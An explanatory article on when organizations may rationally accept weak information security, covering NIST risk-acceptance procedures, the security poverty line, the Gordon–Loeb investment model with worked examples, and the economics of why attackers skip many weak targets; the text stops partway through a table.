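# When Is Knowingly Accepting Low Security the Right Call for an Organization?

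## What does it mean to accept a security risk knowingly?

Risk acceptance is an informed decision to live with a known risk without reducing it further. In information security, the risk is that someone will read, alter, destroy or block access to information or computer systems without permission. Reducing that risk takes money and, in a small organization, mostly time. A team of ten with one engineer, for example, can spend a month hardening its servers or spend it on the work the team exists to do. The team accepts the risk if it knowingly leaves some systems weakly defended to get on with that work, but not if it leaves them that way because nobody noticed there was a choice.

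A threat is anyone or anything that could do harm, from a criminal gang to a careless employee or a flood. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can use, such as a guessable password or a flaw in old software. A breach is a successful break-in. Software makers publish fixes for the flaws they learn about, so an organization that installs updates promptly shuts out attackers who rely on those flaws. Prompt updating doesn't protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. Once an attacker is inside, the harm depends on the blast radius, which is everything they can reach after one break-in. The defender settles much of this in advance, for example by deciding which systems share a machine. A stolen administrator's password for a website exposes the website, and it may also expose the payroll if both are on the same machine.

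Security specialists sort the resulting harm into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when outsiders see data they should not see, integrity fails when somebody improperly changes or destroys data, and availability fails when the people who need a system cannot use it. NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks readers of its short guide for small organizations to grade each system on all three. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The system's overall grade is the highest of the three. In NIST's worked example, accounting records grade low for confidentiality and availability but moderate for integrity, so the whole system is moderate. A team that publishes all its data may feel that it has nothing to protect, and it may be right about confidentiality, but somebody could still change the published numbers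 without being noticed.

No set of protections eliminates all risk. Residual risk is what remains after the chosen protections are in place, and NIST's glossary entry *Acceptable Risk* defines acceptable risk as residual risk that falls within the limits an organization has set for itself. Every organization with a computer accepts some residual risk, but organizations differ in how much they accept and whether anyone there could say what it is.

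### Neglect, forced weakness and chosen weakness

Three organizations could run the same old server with the same vulnerability and look identical to an attacker scanning the internet, but have left it unfixed for different reasons. At the first, nobody has looked at the server since a volunteer set it up, which is neglect. At the second, the weakness is forced, because the staff know about it but have neither the money nor the skill to fix it. At the third, the weakness is chosen, because the director knows about it and what fixing it would cost, and has decided to spend the money on something else.

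One definition of *risk response* in NIST's glossary begins with the words "intentional and informed decision". Only the director who weighed the cost made a decision that was both, because people who neglect a server lack the information and people who cannot pay for better security have no other option to choose.

Some organizations are forced into weak security. Wendy Nather, a security specialist later at Cisco, coined the term "security poverty line" for organizations that cannot afford an effective level of security, and in *security poverty line and junk food* (2011) she described how they get stuck below it. With little money for computing, an organization has no expert of its own, or has one technician who spends the day on repairs and installations and never gets to maintenance. It relies on outside suppliers, loses direct control over its systems, and ends up letting the suppliers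 make risk decisions that it should make itself. Nather's rough survey of what $2,000 would buy at the time found mostly the oldest and least effective products: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner that lists problems the buyer cannot afford to fix. Untangling old systems can double the cost of moving to new ones, so these organizations keep patching and do the minimum that will satisfy an auditor. Nather was arguing against the belief that weak security is simply the result of a bad attitude. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, attribute the condition to a lack of budget, expertise, capability or influence, and they include startups struggling to release a product among the organizations affected.

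It can be hard to tell whether an organization's weak security is forced or chosen, since nearly every poor organization has some money and spends it on something. One way to tell is to ask what it would do with extra money. A school district that would hire a security engineer is below the security poverty line. A research group that would hire another researcher instead has made a choice, even if it describes itself as too small for security.

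Neglect, poverty and deliberate choice call for different remedies. Information can fix some neglect. For poverty, Nather wanted cheaper services, products that arrive already secure, and hands-on help from the wider community. Neither approach does much about a chosen weakness, where a critic has to show that the reasons for it are bad. An organization that says it chose its weakness, as the online forum LessWrong has, is therefore claiming that somebody knew the risk, had an alternative, and turned it down for a reason. A choice can also become neglect over time, when the engineer who weighed the risk leaves, nobody can find the notes, and two years later the server is open only because it has always been open.

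### Five ways to respond to a risk

NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) lists accepting a risk, which means leaving it as it stands, as one of five responses. In NIST's example, the owners of a data center in the northeastern United States know that a big earthquake is possible but rare there, and judge that preparing for one would cost more than it is worth. Two other responses are avoiding a risk and mitigating it. Avoiding a risk means no longer doing the thing that creates it. For example, an organization that finds no practical way to protect a link between two networks can remove the link and have staff carry files across on storage devices. Mitigating a risk means making the harm less likely or less bad, for instance by giving staff who travel to risky places a clean laptop that never connects to the office network.

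The other two responses, sharing and transfer, move some or all of the responsibility or liability to another organization, as a company does when it buys insurance. Small organizations should take seriously NIST's warning that a transfer lowers neither the chance of the event nor the damage it does. After a breach, for example, an insurer can pay the organization but can't make the stolen messages private again.

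An organization can combine acceptance with other responses to a risk. In NIST's example, an organization in an emergency accepts the risk of an unfiltered connection to an outside provider, but only until the emergency ends. It then disconnects to avoid further risk, searches for malicious software that may have come in while the connection was open, and later installs controls that would handle such a connection safely.

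NIST also says that organizations may accept moderate or high risk when the mission compels it. For example, federal agencies may need to share very sensitive information with first responders to stop an imminent terrorist attack. More relevant to a small team, NIST tells organizations to consider what a protection would take away from their other work. They may find that a risk is real but that their limited resources are better used elsewhere. The guidance therefore permits a team to argue that it would rather spend the month on its mission, though NIST does not say when that argument is correct.

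An organization chooses between the responses according to its risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided it can bear. It can consider accepting a risk within that tolerance, but a risk beyond it calls for one of the other responses. NIST wants the limit stated in clear terms, though its guide for small organizations says there is no "correct level". An organization with a high tolerance might deal only with threats that have already hit its peers, while a more cautious one would address further threats and pay for more protection. NIST also concedes that leaders often face more risk than they would like, and that real operations are rarely simple enough for a written limit to settle every case. NIST's guidance covers how an organization decides but leaves the amount of risk to its leaders, who need some way to compare the cost of protection with the expected loss, which is the probability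 of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do.

NIST insists that the risk leaders weigh must include risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation, so third-party loss, the damage that falls on users, partners or others, belongs in the decision from the start. Jisc, which runs digital services for British universities, reports a talk in which Nather compared insecurity to pollution, because even an organization with excellent defenses can suffer from a breach in a service it did not know it depended on. As a rule of thumb, NIST also wants an organization's subordinate bodies to share information so that none can pass a risk to another without the other's informed consent. A website's users are in much the same position as a body that might be handed such a risk, but usually nobody asks for their consent.

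### Who signs, and for how long

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) sets out a seven-step procedure for applying these ideas. Staff prepare by deciding who does what and how much risk the organization will bear. They categorize the system by the harm a breach would do, select protections (which NIST calls controls), put them in place, and assess whether they work. A senior official then authorizes the system to operate or refuses. Staff monitor an authorized system for as long as it runs.

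An organization accepts a risk at the authorization step. The person responsible for the system gives the authorizing official a package containing the plan for protecting the system, an assessor's report on what is missing or broken, and a list of planned fixes with dates and resources. Each deficiency is fixed, put on the list, or accepted by the official as residual risk. An accepted deficiency doesn't have to go on the list, but it stays in the assessor's report, and staff keep watching for changes in the threat, the vulnerability, and the likelihood and size of the harm.

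Under NIST guidance, only the authorizing official can accept a security risk for the organization. A deputy may do the daily work, negotiate with the engineers and review the evidence, but may not make the decision or sign it. NIST gives the purpose as accountability, which fits its description of the job. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or answer for the mission it serves, so they are the people who could have paid for the fix. An engineer who "accepts" a risk without the power to fund a fix has only reported it. If a manager could delegate the signature, the person who gains from skipping the protection would no longer answer for a breach.

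The official can approve a system with conditions, such as limits on who uses it or when, extra logging, or operation only for a short test. The official can also refuse, in which case a new system does not start and a running one stops. If the staff break the conditions, the official can withdraw the approval.

The approval also has a termination date by default, which the official can change as concern rises. An organization may drop the date only if it monitors the system well enough to keep the official continuously informed. Some events force a review before that date. NIST's list of possible triggers includes new information about threats or vulnerabilities, new kinds of data on the system, major software changes, a new law, a change of mission, and credible evidence that someone is targeting the organization. A change of authorizing official also forces a review. The new official reads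 the file and either signs, personally accepting the risk, or reopens the matter.

### What a sound acceptance records

Without the federal procedures, a risk acceptance is a short document that states the risk, who accepted it and why, what it covers, when it expires, and which events would reopen the decision sooner. Here is how one might look for a hypothetical ten-person nonprofit that publishes research data and runs a website where 6,000 readers have accounts.

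| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | The public website, the database of 6,000 accounts and the staff wiki share one server and one administrator login. Anyone who breaks into the website can probably read and change all three. |
| Harm | Confidentiality: moderate (email addresses, private messages between readers). Integrity: moderate (published data). Availability: low (the team can work for a week without the site). Readers would bear most of the harm from leaked messages. |
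| Alternatives | Separate the three systems: four weeks of the only engineer. Move to a hosted service: two weeks, a monthly fee, and the loss of the data tools. Buy insurance: no help to readers. |
| Decision and reason | Accept. The same four weeks will finish the dataset that the team has promised to a funder for March. |
| Scope | This server and the data now on it. No payment details, no personnel files, nothing that belongs to a partner. |
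| Conditions | A weekly backup on another service. The engineer deletes private messages older than one year. |
| Owner | The executive director, who controls the budget. The engineer wrote the assessment and a board member read it before the director signed. |
| Ends | June 30, 2027. |
| Reopens early if | The team or a similar group suffers a breach; somebody publishes an attack on the website software; new kinds of data arrive; the director leaves; evidence appears that somebody is targeting the team. |

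If the only record is a line in meeting notes saying "We accept the risk of getting hacked," nobody can later tell who agreed to it, whether it still holds, or whether it covers the partner files a colleague uploaded in April. Recording the scope matters because small systems grow, and an acceptance written for a comment section tends to end up covering whatever people later add next to it. Recording the reason lets the review check whether the team got what it gave up protection for. If the dataset is still unfinished in March, the team did not get that result, and the director can take this into account when judging the next such request.

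A record of an accepted risk should list the events that would reopen the decision. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing for security chiefs from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos find and exploit software flaws so fast that many existing risk assessments may be out of date. A team that accepted a risk in 2024 because it thought nobody would bother to attack should have reviewed that decision the week the briefing came out. The briefing also urges organizations to rethink how much downtime they will tolerate in order to install fixes quickly. Risk tolerance involves several limits, and a team may have to accept more interruption to reduce its exposure to attack.

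A good acceptance record describes where the organization is weak, so NIST has agencies mark and protect theirs. For the same reason, the nonprofit above should not keep its copy on the staff wiki.

### When signing becomes a habit

Ernest Blankson, a security practitioner with experience in federal, defense and private organizations, thinks that people now overuse risk acceptance. Writing for ISC2, a professional association, he describes a culture of "just write a memo", in which people sign a memo instead of making the expensive decision it was supposed to record. Leaders come to believe that a risk has been handled when it has only been written down. Postponed repairs get harder as systems age. Staff learn that they can accept any risk by signing for it, and exceptions become routine.

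His most useful point is that managers judge accepted risks one at a time, but attackers can exploit them together. Suppose the nonprofit has accepted its shared login and, in separate memos, an outdated website plug-in and the lack of any alarm for unusual activity. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they let an intruder enter through the plug-in, use the login to reach everything, and stay unnoticed for months.

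Blankson's remedy is to keep every memo in one central register, along with the measures that compensate for the weakness and a timetable for repair. His team reviews the register monthly with the people who run the systems, and shows leaders on a dashboard how many memos it has retired. The team also explains to managers what their signature means, and its memo template requires a clear reason why the repair cannot happen now.

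Much of this would suit a small team with a one-page register and a fifteen-minute review, but the evidence for it is one practitioner's experience. Blankson reports that reliance on memos is falling each month but gives no figures. A falling count is also ambiguous, because staff can lower it either by fixing problems or by no longer writing them down. He goes further than NIST in saying that a memo only postpones the risk, so that every acceptance is waiting for a repair. In NIST's earthquake example, no repair is expected or needed. Where an organization has chosen a weakness and doesn't intend to fix it, a repair timetable would be fictitious, though regular review would still make sense.

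### Where a federal framework fits a small team badly

NIST says it built the framework to help federal agencies comply with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Other organizations may use it voluntarily, but it fits small teams poorly, partly because of its length. SP 800-37 runs to 183 pages. NIST's guide for small organizations is only about ten pages, but in it NIST still requires all seven steps, refers readers to its full catalogue of controls, and suggests that they consider buying compliance software. A team that did all of this would spend its month on paperwork, which is a worse use of the time than either of the original options.

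A deeper problem is that the procedure depends on people checking one another. One person runs the system, someone somewhat independent reports its problems, and a senior official decides. NIST allows one person to hold several roles if this creates no conflict of interest. A team of ten has such a conflict because of its size, since only the engineer who built the server is able to assess it, and the director who signs also promised the dataset to the funder. NIST's small guide lets outsiders fill roles, and an afternoon's review by an engineer from another organization would probably help more than any additional form.

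Risk tolerance goes wrong in a similar way. In an agency, leaders set the limit and officials lower down apply it. In a small team, the same few people set the limit and accept the risk at the same time, so they will tend to set the limit just above whatever risk they are considering. Writing the limit down before any particular problem comes up takes little effort and helps guard against this.

Small teams are also less able to refuse a risk. An agency can switch off one system and keep running the others, but a team whose website is its product would have to close, so nobody refuses and the signed approval means little. NIST considers it impractical to authorize systems without end dates unless software handles a substantial part of the monitoring. Few small teams can arrange that, so they are better off with short acceptances that expire automatically.

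The procedure also assumes that the person signing had another option. Jisc's account of Nather's talk includes the complaint that most guidance suits organizations above the security poverty line. For an organization below it, a signed acceptance can make a lack of money look like a decision. Nather's 2011 article ends by challenging her own profession to say what a 50-person company should buy, even with a blank check, and then to say what its risk is "without using colors". The grades in the nonprofit's record are open to the same objection. "Moderate" describes how bad a breach would be, but not how likely one is or how much four weeks of the engineer's time would reduce that likelihood.

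## How much security is worth paying for?

NIST leaves it to leaders to decide how much risk to accept. Economists usually advise adding protection until the next dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this advice into a model that researchers still build on. In some cases the best amount to add is nothing, so a team that wants to accept a risk can support its case with more than a feeling that security costs too much.

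### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers one set of information, such as a customer list or a website, over one period, for example a year. Let v be the probability of a breach with the protections already in place, and L the damage a breach would do in dollars, so that vL is the expected loss. (In the 2002 paper L also includes the chance that anybody attacks at all. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plainer restatement, has a single breach probability.) The organization can spend a further z dollars, which lowers the breach probability from v to S(z, v). Spending always helps, but each dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount of money brings the probability to zero. The net benefit of spending z is

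(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

or the drop in expected loss minus its price. Finding the best z requires a formula for S, and Gordon and Loeb's simpler one is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how well money works. If α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability, and halving it again takes another $200,000. At any level of spending, the next dollar lowers the expected loss by αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1). Spending should stop when that saving has fallen to one dollar, so we set the expression equal to 1 and solve for z:

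best z = ((αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

The first dollar saves αβvL, and each later dollar saves less. When v is at or below 1/(αβL), the first dollar saves $1 or less, so the best further spending is zero.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the organization already has some security, such as a firewall and an employee who spends some time on it, and z is only what the organization adds to this. A best z of zero therefore means keeping the existing security and adding nothing.

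### A worked example

In an invented example, an organization with L = $2 million, α = 0.00001 and β = 1 has a threshold of v = 5%. If its yearly chance of a breach is 5%, it should add no security spending. At 10% it should spend about $41,000, and at 30% about $145,000. The table gives the yearly cost of each choice, which is the spending plus the remaining expected loss. The lowest figure in each row marks the best choice.

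| Breach probability before further spending | Spend nothing | Spend $41,000 | Spend $145,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $112,000 | $186,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $183,000 | $227,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $466,000 | $390,000 |

At 10%, the best plan still leaves a breach probability of about 7%, because reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. The plan is only $17,000 better than doing nothing.

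Nobody knows v this precisely, and a team that can't tell 5% from 10% can't tell whether to spend nothing or $41,000. Spending $41,000 when v is 5% costs $12,000 more than the best plan, and spending nothing when v is 10% costs $17,000 more. But spending nothing when v is 30% costs $210,000 more. With this breach function, a team that is unsure should use its average estimate, not its lowest one. If it thinks 5%, 10% and 30% are equally likely, the average is 15% and the best spending is about $73,000. Many small organizations have put v low because attackers had little to gain from each of them, but AI may be raising v.

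### The 37% rule

In each row of the example, the best spending is at most a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that this always holds when β = 1. For higher β, the ceiling is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 30% at β = 2 and rises toward 1/e, about 37%, as β grows. They found the same 1/e ceiling for their other breach function, described below.

The bound follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best plan spends z and leaves an expected loss of R. The next dollar would then reduce the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. If every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, the z dollars together shrank the loss by a factor of at least e^(z/R). The original loss vL was therefore at least R × e^(z/R), so z ≤ R × ln(vL/R). The right-hand side is largest when R = vL/e, where it equals vL/e, so z is at most vL/e.

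The rule assumes that earlier dollars reduce risk more than later ones, which may not hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the rule to a large family of breach functions, and Willemson and Hausken with showing that it does not always hold outside that family. Some protections do almost nothing until they are complete. For example, changing nine of ten shared passwords achieves little if a thief needs only the tenth. A measure that removes nearly all the risk once complete, and none before then, is worth buying at any price up to nearly the whole expected loss.

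Fixed costs, such as a contractor's minimum fee or the week it takes to learn a new tool, also break the rule, and small teams face them often. If any improvement in the 30% row first required a flat $100,000, the total would rise to $245,000, or 41% of the expected loss, and the purchase would still be worthwhile. In the 10% row, a flat fee of $20,000 would wipe out the $17,000 gain, and the best spending would drop to zero. Where the rule holds, 37% is a ceiling, and a team that treated it as a budget would overspend in every row of the table.

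### When the loss falls on other people

So far L is only the organization's own loss, because Gordon and Loeb left out harm to others. A later extension, summarized in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, adds that harm to the private loss to find the level of security spending that is best for everyone combined.

In the earlier example of an organization with a 5% breach probability, the best further spending was zero. If a breach would also do $2 million of harm to its users, L becomes $4 million and the best spending rises to about $41,000. That spending would cut expected losses by about $29,000 a year for the users and by the same amount for the organization. Because the organization pays the full $41,000, it ends up $12,000 worse off than if it had spent nothing more, although it and its users together are $17,000 better off.

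An organization that counts only its own losses will therefore conclude in good faith that it should spend nothing on security, and still underestimate the total cost of a breach. When a team says it has weighed that cost and accepts it, it is worth checking whose costs it included in L. Even if L includes users' costs, whether the team may expose users to the risk is partly a question of duty.

### Assets that are not worth defending or keeping

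Weakness is a poor guide to where money should go. Gordon and Loeb's other breach function is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

and here money works badly on assets that are very exposed. With α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 takes a breach probability of 50% down to 25%, but it takes one of 95% down only to about 90%. If L is $2 million, that first purchase saves $500,000 in the one case and $95,000 in the other, less than it costs. With these numbers the best spending rises with v to a peak of roughly $636,000 at about 87%, then falls steeply and is zero again from about 95% upward.

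Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm that wants to sell one of its units. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than even partial secrecy is worth.

The calculation gives an optimal spend of zero both for an asset that is nearly safe and for one that is nearly indefensible. However, the expected loss is $100,000 at a 5% breach probability and $1.9 million at 95%. In the model, the organization can choose only z, the amount it spends on security. In practice, it can also delete the data or never collect it, which NIST calls avoiding a risk. An asset is worth keeping only if its value to the organization exceeds its expected loss plus the cost of protecting it. If a mailing list or an archive of private messages fails that test, keeping it with weak protection is a mistake. Teams rarely make this comparison for old data because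 storing it seems free.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems. In its model, a firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending that use. More capable systems get wider access to data and more authority to act, so they make a breach worse. If λ is how bad the firm's breaches are and θ is the system's capability, the first unit of defensive spending saves λθ. When λθ is 1 or less, the best amount of dedicated defense is zero. Choi cautions that this leaves the exposure added by AI fully open but does not change the firm's ordinary security, so a breach of the whole firm is not certain.

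Once λθ passes 1, the firm starts to pay for defense. If its breaches are severe enough, a more capable system can also make it best to deploy AI less widely, which amounts to holding less of the asset. When breaches also harm outsiders, society would want the firm to hold back in more cases. Choi also lets the firm reduce λ by separating its data and limiting what each system can reach. The cost of doing this rises steeply, so a firm may sensibly leave some of the exposure in place, which Choi calls "rational security debt". A small team can often shrink its blast radius more cheaply than it can lower its breach probability, for instance by deleting old messages, but Gordon and Loeb's model has no term for that.

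### Waiting for an attack and then fixing

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the organization decides once, before any attack. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, lets it decide repeatedly. In each round, an attacker looks for the cheapest way into a system and uses it if the attack is profitable. The defender knows that several ways in exist but is unsure which is the cheapest until an attack reveals it. The defender then closes that hole and the attacker moves to the next cheapest, until the remaining ways in cost more to use than they yield.

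Fixing everything in advance wastes money on holes that nobody would have tried. Suppose a system has ten possible weaknesses, each costing $10,000 to fix, and attackers will use three of them. Fixing all ten costs $100,000. If each successful attack does $15,000 of damage, waiting to fix weaknesses until they are attacked costs $75,000 in damage and repairs, so waiting is cheaper. If each attack does $30,000 of damage, waiting costs $120,000, so fixing everything is cheaper. A defender who knew which three to fix would pay $30,000 and suffer no attacks, so even partial knowledge is valuable. If someone can spend a day finding the most obvious holes, doing so is probably better than either strategy.

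Böhme and Moore find that the right balance between investing in security up front and upgrading later depends on how much the defender knows about coming attacks and how much extra waiting costs. They also find, surprisingly, that underinvestment can be rational even when good defenses exist and work regardless of what anyone else does. This is the most credible argument a team can give for dealing with security problems as they come up.

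The argument holds only if the defender notices the attack, survives it, and still has something to protect. A defaced website with a backup meets these conditions, and so does a comment section hit by spam. A stolen archive of private messages doesn't, because the first attack takes everything and fixing the vulnerability afterwards can't make the messages private again. The argument also fails when a quiet intruder goes unnoticed, because a team that doesn't look for intrusions learns nothing from them.

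The fix also has to come quickly. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that the median time to fully fix a critical vulnerability is 43 days, almost two weeks longer than a year before. That figure covers organizations of all sizes, and a small team with one server may be much faster. A team that takes six weeks is not following the strategy that Böhme and Moore describe, because the attacker can return through the same hole before it is fixed.

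In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) tested how much an organization gains by adjusting its security spending when attacks come in bursts. In their model, each attack temporarily makes another more likely, and protection loses value with age. They simulated a large organization that faces about 60 attacks a year. Without further spending, 65% of them succeed, costing an average of $10,000 each. The best policy raises spending during a burst and cuts expected yearly losses from about $395,000 to $142,000. It does up to 15% better than the best constant rate of spending.

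Little of that 15% seems to come from reacting to attacks. For an organization starting with no added protection, the reactive policy beat a spending schedule fixed in advance by less than 1% when the schedule used the correct average number of attacks but made no allowance for bursts. The reactive policy's advantage was 8 to 11% over a schedule that assumed 27 attacks a year. A fixed schedule improves on a constant rate mainly by spending early in the year, when protection has longest to work. So for the organization in this simulation, knowing roughly how often it is attacked matters more than reacting quickly. The comparison also slightly favors waiting, because every loss in the model is modest and the organization always survives.

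### How big is L for a small organization?

Published estimates of the cost of a security incident differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (Palmer, 2026) reports IBM's global average of $4.99 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 US insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025 and found a median loss of about $38,000 among businesses with less than $25 million in revenue. Losses were at least 3% of revenue in the worst 10% of cases and more than 7% in the worst 2.5%, where they started at around $1 million.

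A small team estimating its expected loss should use neither IBM's figure nor the median. Verizon's analysts prefer medians because a few enormous losses distort an average, and they decline to publish their average. That makes sense for describing a typical breach, but expected loss in the Gordon–Loeb model is a probability times an average, which should include the enormous losses. If small-firm losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, then a median of $38,000 and a top 2.5% starting at $1 million imply an average of about $150,000. This is probably too low, since the same method gives about $740,000 for the whole dataset, whose true average Verizon puts in seven figures.

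The claims data also understate losses in some ways and overstate them in others. They leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, so Verizon calls its figures floors. But they also leave out the nearly half of claims on which the insurer paid nothing, which makes the typical incident look worse than it was. Losses from lawsuits, fines and other liability to outsiders appear in only 6.4% of claims, partly because lawsuits take years. Users who suffer harm and never sue do not appear, so the data are of little use for estimating third-party loss.

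Some estimates are far higher. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes research by Cyberwrite that compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims data. Some large victims lost up to 140 times the threshold for the top claims, and several small firms closed permanently. These figures may overstate typical losses, because Cyberwrite sells models that estimate such losses and advises insurers to use them to set coverage, and because incidents documented in detail are likely to be the bad ones. The closures still matter, because a firm that has closed has lost more than its insurer paid out.

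The next table shows how much the choice of L affects the breach probability above which it pays to spend anything more on security. It covers an expensive measure that halves the chance of a breach for $100,000 and a cheap one that halves it for $1,000.

| Loss from a breach (L) | Halving costs $100,000 | Halving costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 (median small-firm claim) | Never pays | Above 2.6% |
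| $150,000 (rough small-firm average) | Above 67% | Above 0.7% |
| $1 million (start of the worst 2.5%) | Above 10% | Above 0.1% |
| $4.99 million (IBM's global average) | Above 2% | Above 0.02% |

Reasonable people could disagree about almost every cell in the middle column. In the last column, buying is nearly always right, since few organizations online could honestly put their yearly chance of a breach below 0.7%. A team therefore needs a good estimate of L for the month-long projects but not for the cheap measures. The claims data suggest that a small organization with little sensitive data can often skip the month-long projects.

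### What a delay costs

If the hypothetical nonprofit in the previous section spent four weeks separating its systems, the delay to its dataset would be a greater loss than the engineer's salary for that time.

The model can include the value of the work that security displaces. Suppose each dollar of security spending displaces work worth m dollars to the mission. The net benefit becomes (v − S)L − mz, and the solution is the same as before with L/m in place of L. In the worked example, m = 2 cuts the best spending from $41,000 to zero at a 10% breach probability, and from $145,000 to about $73,000 at 30%. A team whose time really is worth twice its price should therefore buy much less security. This effect is the same size as that of the third-party loss above, but in the opposite direction. A team that doubles the cost because its mission is urgent and also ignores losses to its users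 makes two errors, both of which lead it to spend too little.

Teams are likely to overstate m, the ratio of what an engineer's hour is worth to what the team pays for it. An organization that can hire a contractor at the market rate has an m close to 1, however important its work is. The ratio is well above 1 only when the job needs someone the team can't quickly replace and whose other work is holding everyone up. A team that thinks its engineer's hour is worth ten times what it pays should be trying hard to hire another engineer. If it isn't, it probably doesn't believe its own estimate.

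Breaches also take time. Almost 70% of the claims that Verizon could break down by type include response and recovery costs. Only about 10% include business interruption, but it accounts for about 22% of the money lost. If the same engineer would spend weeks cleaning up after a breach, those weeks are also worth m times their price. If the whole loss is staff time, m cancels out and the urgency of the mission doesn't affect the decision.

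When the mission has no price, a team can do the whole calculation in weeks of work instead of money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that separating the nonprofit's systems would take four weeks and cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. To justify the work in the first year alone, a breach would have to set the team back at least 80 weeks. If the separation lasts for three years, that threshold falls to about 27 weeks. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so a team that uses it without adjustment will undervalue repairs that last.

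The timing of security work also matters. The nonprofit might lose its funder if it falls four weeks behind before the March deadline, while the same delay in April would only put off the next project. This supports accepting the risk until the deadline and doing the security work afterwards, though many teams will have another deadline by then.

Harm to the readers is hard to measure in weeks of delay. The staff can say how many weeks they would delay a dataset to keep 6,000 people's messages private, but the readers would probably give a higher number, and there is no formula for choosing between the two.

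### Losses that end the organization

Gordon and Loeb assume that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss of $50,000 and a 5% chance of losing $1 million. They explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, because no decision-maker would be indifferent to risk at that scale. They note that a risk-averse organization should spend more than their formula gives, but they don't say how much more, since that depends on how risk-averse it is.

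How much security is worth paying for also depends on who is deciding. A foundation that supports fifty small groups can be nearly neutral about losing one, especially if another could take over the work, but the staff and users of the group at risk can't be. A group's director who reasons like the foundation is taking a risk on their behalf and perhaps should tell them.

For most small organizations, the relevant question is how large a loss they could absorb. A loss of 7% of annual revenue is about 26 days of income. A team with three months of reserves would get through it, but one with two weeks might not. The second team may be better off adding its next $20,000 to reserves than spending it on a security project, because reserves would also cover a lost grant or a late payment, although they would not help the people whose data leaked.

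## Why have many weakly defended organizations escaped attack?

Many small organizations have run old software behind weak passwords for years without a serious breach. Their staff may conclude that v, the breach probability in the Gordon–Loeb model, is low for them. Whether it stays low depends on why it was low.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, examines why many ordinary internet users escape attack despite weak security. It cites a survey by the security company Webroot in which 90% of users shared a password across accounts and 14% had never changed their banking password. Even among system administrators, fewer than 40% had installed a long-available fix against a worm called Slapper. Yet the paper also cites estimates that thieves hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

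That is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. The rule assumes an attacker who picks one victim, tries every way in and doesn't give up. Some people and organizations face such an attacker, but there aren't enough attackers for everyone to face one. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that even if there were two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers worldwide, there would be 1,000 internet users for each of them.

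### Profit on average

Florêncio and Herley therefore replaced the single determined attacker with one who wants money and attacks a crowd. The profit from attacking N people in one particular way is

(1 − F) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C

where F is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud, p₁ is the probability that the first person falls for the attack, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and C is the cost of attacking all N. Each p falls as the person takes more care. Somebody who takes no care at all adds only one term to a very long sum. If the whole sum comes to less than C, a rational attacker doesn't run the attack, and the careless escape along with everyone else.

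For example, suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. The trick is so simple that, say, 100 attackers try it, and they have to share the money in the same accounts. If each account holds $100, each attacker earns on average a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. The account's owner is safe despite having a terrible password, because too few other people make the same mistake for the attack to be worthwhile.

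Florêncio and Herley call this free riding, and they conclude that variety protects a population more than strength does. People can all be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. A small team gets the same benefit from running unusual software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, costs less to build for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Attackers therefore rarely targeted little-used programs.

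An attacker who gets in still has to turn that access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse, and recruiting them is slow. Herley cites a market price of about $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries, or less than 20 cents each. A ten-person nonprofit's wiki would likewise be worth little to most thieves. But the evidence on transfers and prices dates from around 2010 and mostly concerns consumers. Ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, avoids the need for an outside buyer because the owner values the data even if nobody else does. Herley mentions it as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups.

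### The break-even point

Suppose that one organization in 1,000 would yield $2,000 to an attacker and the rest would yield nothing. The average gain is $2 per organization attacked. An attack that costs $5 per organization loses $3 each time, and one that costs $0.50 earns $1.50. For an attacker who tries 100,000 organizations, 100 of which pay, the totals are:

| Cost per organization | Total cost | Total gain | Profit |
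|---|---|---|---|
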